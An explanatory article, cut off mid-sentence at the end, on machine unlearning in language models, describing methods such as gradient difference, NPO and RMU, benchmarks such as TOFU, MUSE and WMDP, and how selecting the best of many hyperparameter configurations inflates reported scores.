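# Hyperparameter tuning and the reliability of reported machine unlearning results

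## What unlearning methods do and which settings they need

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training data, or of a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The term dates from 2015. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Researchers working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since also sought to remove copyrighted books and knowledge useful for building weapons.

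Most unlearning methods train the model further, so they need the same settings as any training run, such as the size of each step and the length of training, and usually a few of their own. These settings, also called hyperparameters, are fixed before the run, and a complete set of them is a configuration. The same method can leave the unwanted knowledge nearly intact under one configuration and reduce the model to producing gibberish under another. Researchers often try many configurations on a benchmark and publish the best result on that same benchmark. This practice, called best-case tuning, makes it hard to tell how much of a published score comes from the method and how much from the search.

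### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The original model was trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the data or knowledge that the model should lose. The retain set $D_r$ is data whose knowledge the model should keep. Unlearning methods train the model on $D_r$ to limit damage to that knowledge, and evaluators test on it to measure the damage. In the textbook case, $D_r$ is everything in $D$ outside $D_f$, but this is rarely practical for a model trained on trillions of words, so researchers use a smaller sample of ordinary text instead.

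The ideal result of unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch with the same procedure but without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as producing a model whose parameters follow the same probability distribution, across the randomness of training, as those of the reference. This is a stronger requirement than agreeing with the reference on a finite list of prompts. In practice the reference normally does not exist, because anyone willing to retrain the model would not need unlearning.

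By this ideal, a model can forget too much as well as too little. A model that never saw a set of news articles can still guess some of the answers to questions about them, so an unlearned model that gets every such question wrong has forgotten too much. This over-unlearning often comes with damage to other knowledge. It can also defeat the purpose of a privacy request. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) points out that an unusually high error on the deleted examples can reveal to an attacker which examples were deleted. For other purposes, such as removing a harmful bias, the same paper aims for the highest possible error on the forget set.

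### Gradient difference

The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$, which is small when the model gives the correct response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a high probability. Gradient ascent adjusts the parameters to raise that loss on the forget set. On its own it tends to ruin the model, so gradient difference adds an ordinary training term on the retain set. In the form that Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, give, the method minimises

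$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big],$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data set named beneath it. If $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ stand for those two averages, one plain gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla \ell_f(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,\nabla \ell_r(\theta).$$

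The learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole step. In ordinary training, a somewhat wrong learning rate often does little more than lengthen training, because the gradient shrinks as the loss nears a minimum, but gradient ascent has no minimum to approach. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization*, using a small linear classifier, that an example the model has already forgotten still changes the parameters by about the same amount at every step, so the parameters can drift from their original values at a constant speed. How far they drift then depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

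The number of epochs, or passes through the forget set, determines the number of steps. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) ran its baseline methods for five epochs with 32 examples per step. That gives about 60 steps for a forget set of 400 questions and about six for a forget set of 40. In runs this short, adding or removing one epoch is a large change.

The retain weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting the target data and preserving the model's other abilities. When it is zero, the method is pure gradient ascent. When it is very high, the retain term dominates and the model hardly forgets, which is called under-unlearning. Maini and colleagues give both terms equal weight, while *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning methods and tests, puts an adjustable weight on each. Only the ratio of the weights affects the balance,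 since multiplying both by the same factor just rescales the loss. The best value of each setting also depends on the others. For example, a stronger retain term can make a learning rate tolerable that would otherwise wreck the model.

### The extra settings of NPO, RMU and SCRUB

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair for gradient ascent, replaces the forget term with

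$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p(y \mid x;\theta)}{p(y \mid x;\theta_{\text{original}})}.$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly an example's gradient shrinks as the model forgets it. The gradient is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ times that of gradient ascent. Once an answer has become 100 times less probable, this factor is about 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.18 at $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

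Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for forget-set text at one chosen layer towards a random vector of length $c$, the steering coefficient, and keeps the activations for retain-set text near their original values. The layer and coefficient depend on each other because the size of ordinary activations varies with the layer, as *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains. The right coefficient also varies with the data. *REVS* (2024) tuned RMU as a baseline on a single language model and chose a coefficient of 1 for forgetting social security numbers and 1,000 for forgetting email addresses, with the same layer and learning rate.

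SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. The published formula fixes the weight on the forget term at 1 and leaves two weights on the retain terms to tune, so lowering both retain weights raises the relative weight of the forget term.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP test

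Three benchmarks recur throughout this literature. One is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained language models on the full set. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which makes forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions. The models learned about the authors only in a short final round of training, so repeating that round without the forget set takes little compute, and TOFU does have a retrained reference model.

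TOFU reports two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. One measurement near zero therefore makes the whole score low. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference. The truth ratio compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A forget quality above the usual threshold of 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models, not that the unlearned model retains as little as possible of the data to be forgotten.

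Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text: either BBC news articles, with a forget set of 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or the Harry Potter books. They test whether the model still

- reproduces passages word for word,
- answers questions about the content,
- betrays that the text was in its training data,
- performs well on the retain set,
- copes with larger forget sets,
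- copes with several requests in a row.

Here too, there is a retrained reference model, which never saw the news articles. Answers to questions about the articles are scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. The original model scores 63.9 and the reference still scores 33.1, so zero is the wrong target. Plain gradient ascent scores 0.0 on both these questions and the retain set.

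The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with four-option multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, count 4,157 questions in one version of their paper, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public data set. A good result is accuracy near 25%, the level of random guessing, with little loss on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Li and colleagues used CUT, an early form of RMU, to lower one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. The methods train on related documents, such as biology papers, as the forget set rather than on the questions themselves, and use Wikipedia text as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement.

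WMDP is used on ordinary pretrained models, so there is no reference model trained without the hazardous material. It is also a multiple-choice test, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy can hide what a model writes when it answers freely, including when unlearning has left it unable to write a sensible reply.

### Extraction strength

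Several of the experiments on tuning use another score, extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer one must hand to the model before it completes the rest correctly. If the answer has $n$ tokens and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces the remainder exactly, then

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

For example, the TOFU answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that gives the whole sentence in reply to the question alone has $k = 0$ and a score of 1. If it needs the first four words, the score is 0.6. If it needs everything through "Historical", the score is 0.1. A model never trained on this author might also complete the sentence with "Fiction", so here too the ideal score on the forget set is low but not necessarily zero. On the retain set, the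 score should stay high.

Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength after comparing five measures under attacks that try to restore the forgotten knowledge, such as adversarial prompts and brief retraining. Its values before and after an attack corresponded more closely overall than those of the other four. Dorna and colleagues later ranked it first of twelve measures, using models whose exposure to the forget set they had controlled. However, it measures only exact recall of particular wordings and does not detect when a model has over-unlearned.

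### Why unlearning is harder to tune than ordinary training

Someone training an ordinary model can watch its loss on held-out data. The loss falls, levels off and eventually rises, so it is sensible to stop at the lowest point and to choose the settings that reach the lowest loss.

Unlearning has no such curve, partly because it has two opposed goals. The news results of Lee and colleagues include two versions of gradient ascent that differ only in how they protect the retain set. One scores 31.0 on the forget-set questions and 27.3 on the retain-set questions, and the other scores 50.2 and 44.8. The original model scored 63.9 and 55.2. The first version forgets more and the second retains more, so a researcher who wants to choose between them, or to pick the best of fifty configurations of a single method, must first decide how much retained knowledge a given amount of forgetting is worth.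 The retain weight in the training loss sets such a trade-off, but it is one of the settings under test.

The loss is also a poor guide to when to stop. Under gradient ascent, its forget term has no lower bound, so it can keep improving while the model collapses. Zhang and colleagues saw this on TOFU, where forget quality rose briefly and then dropped, while model utility fell quickly to zero. Their own loss is bounded below, and by their analysis the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. This makes more stopping points acceptable, but the loss still doesn't show which one is best. A later checkpoint may also have forgotten less than an earlier one. With gradient difference, Maini and colleagues saw models lose utility and gain forget quality at first, then regain some utility and lose some forget quality.

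Researchers therefore use a criterion other than the loss to decide when to stop. Lee and colleagues stop at the first epoch in which performance on the retain set falls below that of the retrained reference model, or after ten epochs if it never does, so their rule can't be applied without a reference model. When the aim is privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues use a rule that needs no reference model. They save the model after every epoch, measure the final model's error on new examples of the same kind as the forget set, and go back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to this value. The choice of either rule affects the published score, but papers may not list it among their hyperparameters.

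### Three claims that one score may carry

Suppose a paper reports an extraction strength of 0.05 on TOFU's 400 forget-set questions, with almost no loss of utility, and this result came from the best of fifty configurations.

The number may be a claim that one particular model has forgotten. The forty-nine rejected runs matter little to someone who plans to use that model, as long as the tests are sound. Even then, the tests support only a claim about what they measure, which is well short of exact unlearning.

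A reported result may instead be a claim that the method can succeed with the right settings. One good run, if it can be repeated, is enough to support that claim, which can be well worth knowing when the method is new.

Readers comparing methods generally want to know whether a method usually succeeds, so that someone who applies it to a different forget set or model, with reasonable settings and a modest search, can expect a similar result. The forty-nine rejected runs are relevant because they are also results of the method. The dispute over best-case tuning is about whether a score showing that one model has forgotten, or that a method can succeed, is also evidence that the method usually succeeds.

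## Why choosing the best run inflates the reported score

If a researcher tries fifty configurations of an unlearning method and publishes the best score, that score will, on average, be higher than the same configuration would get if tested again. This happens even when every run is done correctly. The gap is larger when more of the configuration's lead came from chance.

### Three sources of overstatement

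Every score contains some noise, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a training run depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. Picking the highest score therefore favours configurations whose scores the noise happened to raise.

The best run's settings may also suit only the benchmark's forget set. They would work there again if the run were repeated, but fail on a different forget set. For example, the steering coefficients that *REVS* chose for RMU on two forget sets differed by a factor of 1,000.

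Finally, the selection score (the number used to choose among configurations) may not measure what researchers care about. If the score is extraction strength, for example, the search could select a configuration that disrupts the wording of a fact without removing the knowledge.

These three parts add up. For the chosen configuration, let $S$ be the published score and $E$ its average score on the same forget set over many fresh runs and fresh questions. Let $G$ be its average over other forget sets and models of the kind a reader has in mind, and $V$ its value there on the quality that matters, all on one scale where higher is better. Then

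$$S - V = \underbrace{(S - E)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(E - G)}_{\text{fit to one case}} + \underbrace{(G - V)}_{\text{gap in the measure}}.$$

Larger test sets and more repeats reduce only the noise. Asking ten thousand questions about the same twenty TOFU authors and repeating every run a hundred times would determine $E$ almost exactly, but would reveal nothing about other authors or about knowledge that the score does not detect.

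### How much luck adds to the best of n scores

Probability theory gives the size of the noise term in a simple case. Suppose that $n$ configurations all have the same true score $\mu$, and that their measured scores vary independently around it with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each measured score is $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, and the best is $\mu + \sigma \max_i Z_i$. On average, the best score exceeds the true score by $\sigma e_n$, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws.

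All $n$ draws fall below a value $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, so

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For two draws the integral equals $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. For most larger $n$ it needs a computer.

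| Configurations tried ($n$) | Expected excess in standard deviations ($e_n$) | Expected excess when $\sigma = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.038 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 |

The first few trials cause most of the inflation. Going from one configuration to six adds 1.27 standard deviations to the best score, while going from 50 to 100 adds only about a quarter of one. For a score where lower is better, such as extraction strength on the forget set, the best run has the lowest score, which is below the true value by the same amount.

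Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods, giving their own method 27 trials (a grid of three values for each of three settings) and the baseline six. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the new method appears better by an average of $(2.00 - 1.27) \times 0.03$, or about 0.02. It has the higher best score 82% of the time, because the highest of the 33 scores is equally likely to come from any of the 33 runs.

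TOFU's forget quality is a p-value, so its inflation is calculated differently. If an unlearned model matches the retrained reference, every value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. A single run then averages 0.5, but the best of $n$ independent runs averages $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.86 for six runs and 0.96 for 27. More runs also raise the chance that at least one clears the pass mark of 0.05. If each run has a 10% chance of clearing it, that chance is 47% with six runs and 94% with 27.

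### Why the formula is an upper guide

The value of $\sigma$ depends partly on the number of questions. An accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions has a sampling error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Near one half, that is about 0.08 on 40 questions and 0.025 on 400, the sizes of TOFU's smallest and largest forget sets. An average of any other per-question score between 0 and 1 has at most this error. Differences between repeated runs, for example with different random seeds, come on top. If a configuration's underlying accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation $\tau$, and the researcher averages $m$ runs, then roughly

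$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

With 400 questions, one run each and $\tau = 0.017$, this gives the 0.03 in the example. Adding questions doesn't reduce the second term, and adding runs barely reduces the first.

Choosing the best configuration on a single forget set inflates the score in a similar way. Suppose 27 configurations perform equally well on average, but their scores on any particular forget set vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.03. The configuration that scores best on one forget set will then score about 0.06 higher there than its average on other forget sets, even if $N$ and $m$ are infinite. Only testing on more forget sets reduces this excess.

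The formula $\sigma e_n$ usually overstates the noise. One reason is that configurations are rarely all equally good. In an unlearning sweep, many either barely change the model or wreck it, and luck could not plausibly make any of those the winner. If only seven of 27 configurations have a realistic chance of winning, the multiplier $e_n$ is about 1.35 instead of 2.00.

The other reason is that all configurations answer the same questions. If a benchmark contains unusually easy questions, every score rises together, and this shared shift doesn't affect which configuration wins. When every pair of scores has errors with correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess is $\sigma e_n \sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.75$, this is half of $\sigma e_n$, the value for uncorrelated errors.

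Models tend to fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% that independent mistakes would produce. At the classifiers' average accuracy of about 76%, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would cut the 0.02 advantage in the example to about 0.014. Models from a large random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, were also highly similar. However, such runs share only the questions, so this correction does not apply to noise from random seeds.

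Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 language-model leaderboards by repeatedly drawing random subsets of each benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 competing models, it was 0.9 points. The simple formula would give nearly 5 points for 173 equal and independent models at the leaders' score of 79.2%. Even 0.9 points matters, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller.

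The formula gives a rough upper limit only when the researcher lists the configurations in advance. A researcher who looks at each result before choosing the next configuration can adapt to the quirks of the test questions. Mania and colleagues note that the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k}$ for a fixed list of $k$ models, but in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ under some simple adaptive strategies.

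### From gene data to nested validation

Much of the evidence on this bias comes from medical statistics, where data sets with thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients made it hard to ignore. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated data sets of 40 patients in two equal groups, with 6,000 gene measurements per patient. There was no real difference between the groups, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new patients. They then tuned two standard classifiers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The error rate of the best setting averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for the other. For the first, the apparent error was below 30% in 18.5% of the simulated data sets.

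Varma and Simon explain the result by supposing that all $K$ settings have the same true error and that each independent estimate is as likely to fall below it as above. The lowest estimate is then below the true error with probability $1 - (1/2)^K$, which is about 98% for six settings.

Their remedy is nested validation, which treats the search for settings as part of the method under test:

1. Set aside one part of the data.
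2. Run the whole search on the remainder and choose a winner.
3. Score that winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with other parts set aside, and average the scores.

The score in step 3 was not used to make the choice, so luck in the search cannot inflate it. On the pure-noise data, nested validation gave an average error of 54.2% for the first classifier. This is slightly too pessimistic, because each round trained on 39 patients instead of 40. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) traces the procedure, which is older than its name, to 1974 work by the statistician Mervyn Stone.

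Nested validation scores the whole procedure of searching a grid and keeping the winner, which may choose different settings in different rounds. In unlearning studies, testing on held-out questions about the same forget set removes the inflation from picking a setting that happened to suit the questions used for tuning. Holding out whole forget sets also reveals settings that work only on one forget set. Neither kind of holdout corrects for a metric that measures the wrong thing.

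In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that the bias can exceed the differences researchers are trying to measure. They tested a classifier on 13 standard data sets, both with tuning done once on all the data and with tuning repeated within each round of cross-validation. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13. On a breast cancer data set the difference was 1.19 percentage points, while three competing classifiers, each retuned on every split of the data, differed by at most 0.22 points.

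This bias does not cancel out when every method is tuned the same way. Cawley and Talbot also examined a popular shortcut that tunes on the first five splits of the data and reuses the median settings on the rest. On a heart disease data set, the shortcut lowered one classifier's error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. The methods with the noisiest selection scores gained most from it.

A noisy search can also pick worse settings, as well as overstate how good they are. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale setting to a more flexible version with a separate scale for each input. On the heart data, the flexible version had a better selection score, but its error on new data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version could have matched the simple one by making all its scales equal, but the extra settings gave the search more ways to fit noise. An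 unlearning method that adds several settings of its own to the learning rate and number of epochs runs the same risk, especially when the benchmark is small.

Authors can also choose among variants of a method, or among methods, after seeing the results. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) found considerable optimistic bias from reporting only the best of 124 results on high-dimensional data. It treats the choice of settings and the choice of method as separate sources of bias. Nested validation works well for the choice of settings, but extending it to the choice of method takes a lot of computation and makes the result hard to interpret.

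A newer proposal tries to keep the benefit with less computation. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the winning prompt's score in one search from the score to expect if the same search were run again with the same budget and its winner were tested on new questions. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts after the search and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. One part determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other part is used to score the result. In tests with eleven language models, this could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. The method doesn't repeat the search itself, so its statistical guarantees apply only to the shortlist from that one search.

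### How the search space can decide the winner

Two honest hyperparameter searches can support different conclusions even when noise is negligible. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. They trained an image classifier with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which adapts its step sizes. Gradient descent looked better when they tuned only the learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the two performed about equally well.

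The difference in the first comparison was statistically significant, and repeating it with more seeds or more test images would only have confirmed it. The mistake was to conclude that one method was better in general, when it had been shown to be better only within the grids searched. Similarly, an unlearning baseline can look weak because its grid omits the values at which it performs well. This can make a new method look better even when the new method's own score isn't inflated.

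Cooper and colleagues call a tuning procedure deceptive if, within a given compute budget, one search space would lead a researcher to a conclusion and another to its opposite. Their defence is to draw a conclusion only when repeated searches support it. They ran 200 random configurations of each optimiser over a range that suited Adam, then drew small random subsets of the results 10,000 times and recorded which conclusion each subset supported. About 79% of the subsets contradicted the claim that gradient descent beats Adam, so a researcher would reject the claim if they required 75% agreement but conclude nothing if they required 80%. The defence still depends on searching a sensible range, and its theoretical guarantee applies only when the allowed search distributions differ by a limited amount.

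### The objection from ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine-learning researchers have tuned models on the same public test sets for years, but two large studies found little overfitting as a result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Tuning to the old images probably didn't cause the drop, because the newest models would then have lost the most accuracy. Models kept almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

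Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. In their ImageNet experiments, changing how strongly human labellers had to agree on an image moved average accuracy by about 14 points. They acknowledge that their data cannot exclude a loss from tuning that is roughly the same for every model, though such a loss would not change how the models rank.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test of whether people tune to the test set. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, scores entries on a public part of the test set during a contest and on a private part at the end. In most contests the split is random, so a gap between the two scores is evidence of tuning to the public part. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of such tuning across 120 contests. Among the top entries the effect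 was typically under one percentage point, although the largest contest in their detailed analysis had received more than 35,000 submissions.

These findings are strong evidence that choosing the best run doesn't always ruin a benchmark. They also fit the theory, because large test sets and similar models both keep the noise term small.

### Whether the same conditions hold for unlearning

Test set size is the clearest difference. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and most of their exceptions had very small test sets, including one with a public part of 90 examples. TOFU's largest forget set has only 400 questions. Under the $\sqrt{(\log k)/N}$ rule for a fixed list of models, testing 27 configurations on those questions leaves about 14 times as much room for error as testing 35,000 submissions on that largest contest's 249,000 public examples.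 WMDP has more than 3,000 questions in all, which is much closer to the suggested minimum, although each of its subjects has fewer.

The number of questions can also overstate how much evidence a benchmark provides. One of the Kaggle exceptions had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. TOFU's 400-question set covers only 20 authors, and its 40-question set covers two. The number of questions is the relevant sample size for a claim about other questions on those authors, but for a claim about forgetting other authors, the sample size is closer to 20 or two.

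TOFU also uses test items differently from a Kaggle contest. A Kaggle contestant trains on one set of examples and uses the public scores only to choose among models. On TOFU, the method trains directly on the forget-set questions, and the benchmark then scores the model on those questions or paraphrases of them. This is appropriate if the aim is to forget exactly that material, but it makes it easier to choose settings that fit one case. WMDP keeps its questions out of training, so it is closer to an ordinary test set.

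Ordinary hyperparameter tuning can find good settings and still overestimate their scores. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of published tuning runs. It distinguishes an inflated selection score, which the researchers expect in any search on limited data, from overtuning, in which a setting is replaced by one that does worse on new data. Among runs where tuning had brought a measurable gain at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting did worse on new data than the default or first one tried. The rates varied widely between collections, and the risk was greatest with little data.

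Noise alone can explain only a small inflation of the reported score. On a test of 400 questions, luck in the choice of questions would raise the best score among 27 equally good configurations by about 0.05 at most, and by less after accounting for correlated errors. That could reverse the order of two methods whose scores are 0.02 apart, but it could not make a method that leaves most of the knowledge in place look like one that removes it.

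The Kaggle evidence has little bearing on hyperparameter settings that suit only one case. In Kaggle contests, the private examples usually came from the same source as the public ones, and contestants did not have to retrain their models for a new task. Someone who takes settings from an unlearning paper will normally apply them to a different forget set and often to a different model. Roelofs and colleagues found substantial gaps between public and private scores when the two sets of examples differed in kind, and they suggest that such shifts may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

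## When tuning on the data to be forgotten is legitimate

Choosing settings by their scores on the test data is normally a mistake in machine learning. Dorna and colleagues argue that unlearning is different, because the developer already knows what the model should forget. Their argument is about TOFU and MUSE, and it has four premises:

1. The ban on tuning with test data protects claims about generalisation. A test set stands in for future inputs that nobody has seen yet.
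2. An unlearning request names its target. The developer has the forget set before starting, and the aim is to erase that particular set.
3. Testing the model on this set and adjusting the settings until it has forgotten is therefore part of doing the job thoroughly before release.
4. The tests may use only what a developer would have in practice. This excludes metrics that need a retrained reference, or fresh data from exactly the same source as the forget set.

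The fourth premise keeps the exercise realistic, because settings chosen using a retrained reference model show what a method could do with information its users won't have. This premise rules out metrics such as TOFU's forget quality, which requires such a model.

Dorna and colleagues followed the argument in their own comparison of methods. They chose each configuration by the harmonic mean of a memorisation score $M$ and a utility score $U$, where

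$$M = \mathrm{HM}(1-\text{ES},\; 1-\text{EM},\; 1-\text{PP},\; 1-\text{TR}).$$

HM is the harmonic mean, ES is extraction strength, EM is a related measure of exact recall, PP is the probability of a paraphrased answer and TR is the truth ratio. $U$ combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish. The reported score is the harmonic mean of $M$, $U$ and a privacy score that requires a retrained reference model. $M$ and $U$ were therefore used both to select the configuration and to compute its reported score.

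### What the argument justifies

The argument is sound for a developer with a single request. Suppose the request covers 400 specific questions and answers, and the developer tests the final model on all 400. Picking this model from fifty candidates does not inflate the result, because the request contains no other questions on which the model could do worse.

This holds only for the listed questions. Paraphrases are a sample of the many ways to ask the same thing, and retain-set questions are a sample of everything the model should still know. A researcher who tunes on either and then reports the same scores will tend to overstate the result. Dorna and colleagues include both in their selection score, and they acknowledge that it is unsettled whether selection metrics must be separate from the published ones.

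The argument also doesn't establish how a method will do on the next request, which readers of a ranking usually want to know. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned the JensUn method on TOFU's 400-question forget set. On a small language model, it scored 82.8 out of 100 on that set, where the score is forgetting minus damage to retained knowledge. With the same settings, it scored 2.7 on the 200-question set because it wiped out nearly all the retained knowledge as well. Each figure comes from one run, so an unlucky seed may explain part of the drop.

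A researcher can tune on the forget set and still make a claim about the method by using nested validation across several forget sets and computing the final scores on fresh paraphrases and retain-set questions. The compute used for the search would then count toward the method's total. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, removed half the images of one class from an image classifier. Retraining took 1,559 seconds and one run of their method took 227, so trying seven configurations takes longer than retraining. Large language models take far more compute to retrain, which leaves room for a longer search.

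### Exact strings, concepts and stopping points

The case for tuning on the data to be forgotten is strongest when the target is an exact string, such as a phone number, because the developer has the whole target and can check whether the model still produces it. However, the number of prompts that might draw the string out is unlimited, and a search using a weak metric can select a model that scores well without having forgotten it. Yüce and colleagues point out that extraction strength is zero for a model that gets every token right except the last. A search that minimises it could therefore select a model that recites the phone number with only the final digit wrong. A developer would do better to also measure how close the output comes to the string, and to test the chosen model with prompts that weren't used in the search.

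The second premise is harder to apply to concept removal. Someone asks to remove a subject, and the forget set is only one possible set of text about that subject. Dorna and colleagues note that WMDP has no defined set of training text to erase.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how misleading tests on familiar wordings can be. They taught small language models invented facts, produced 820 unlearned versions, and trained reference models that never saw the facts to be forgotten. Some unlearned versions looked adequate because they matched the reference on wordings used in training. On new wordings, these versions still assigned higher probability to the forgotten answers than to comparable facts that no model had learned. The average difference was 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17 in probability. When the target is a concept, some wordings therefore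 need to be kept out of both the unlearning and the selection.

A stopping rule that compares the model with a retrained reference, as the MUSE rule does, breaks the fourth premise. But without the reference, it is easy to forget too much. On Dorna and colleagues' selection score, the retrained reference would get only about 0.47, while a gradient-difference model that had badly over-unlearned got 0.87. For privacy, they conclude, it is crucial to stop once the model has returned to its "default" behaviour, but it is hard to know what that behaviour is.

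One substitute for a retrained reference is to compare the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned. Yang and Yeung prove, under strong assumptions, that a selection rule without a retrained reference can work only if the developer can infer the right level of forgetting from what they observe. Never-learned facts show that level when the forgotten facts are arbitrary, but not when the rest of the data makes them guessable. On TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, against about 8 on new questions of a similar kind. The test built on this comparison therefore required a level of forgetting that the reference itself does not reach, and it rejected all 16 candidate models in each of three repeats.

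A retrained reference is only one random draw from the models that retraining could produce. Yang and Yeung trained three references for one model in each of five families and compared their losses fact by fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families. Tuning a model to match one reference more closely than that mostly fits noise. A researcher can still use a reference to score models after choosing them, as Dorna and colleagues do for privacy, because the score then doesn't influence the choice.

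### Validation scores for privacy and bias removal

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tune image classifiers with images that belong to neither the training set nor the test set. They choose the configuration with the lowest value of

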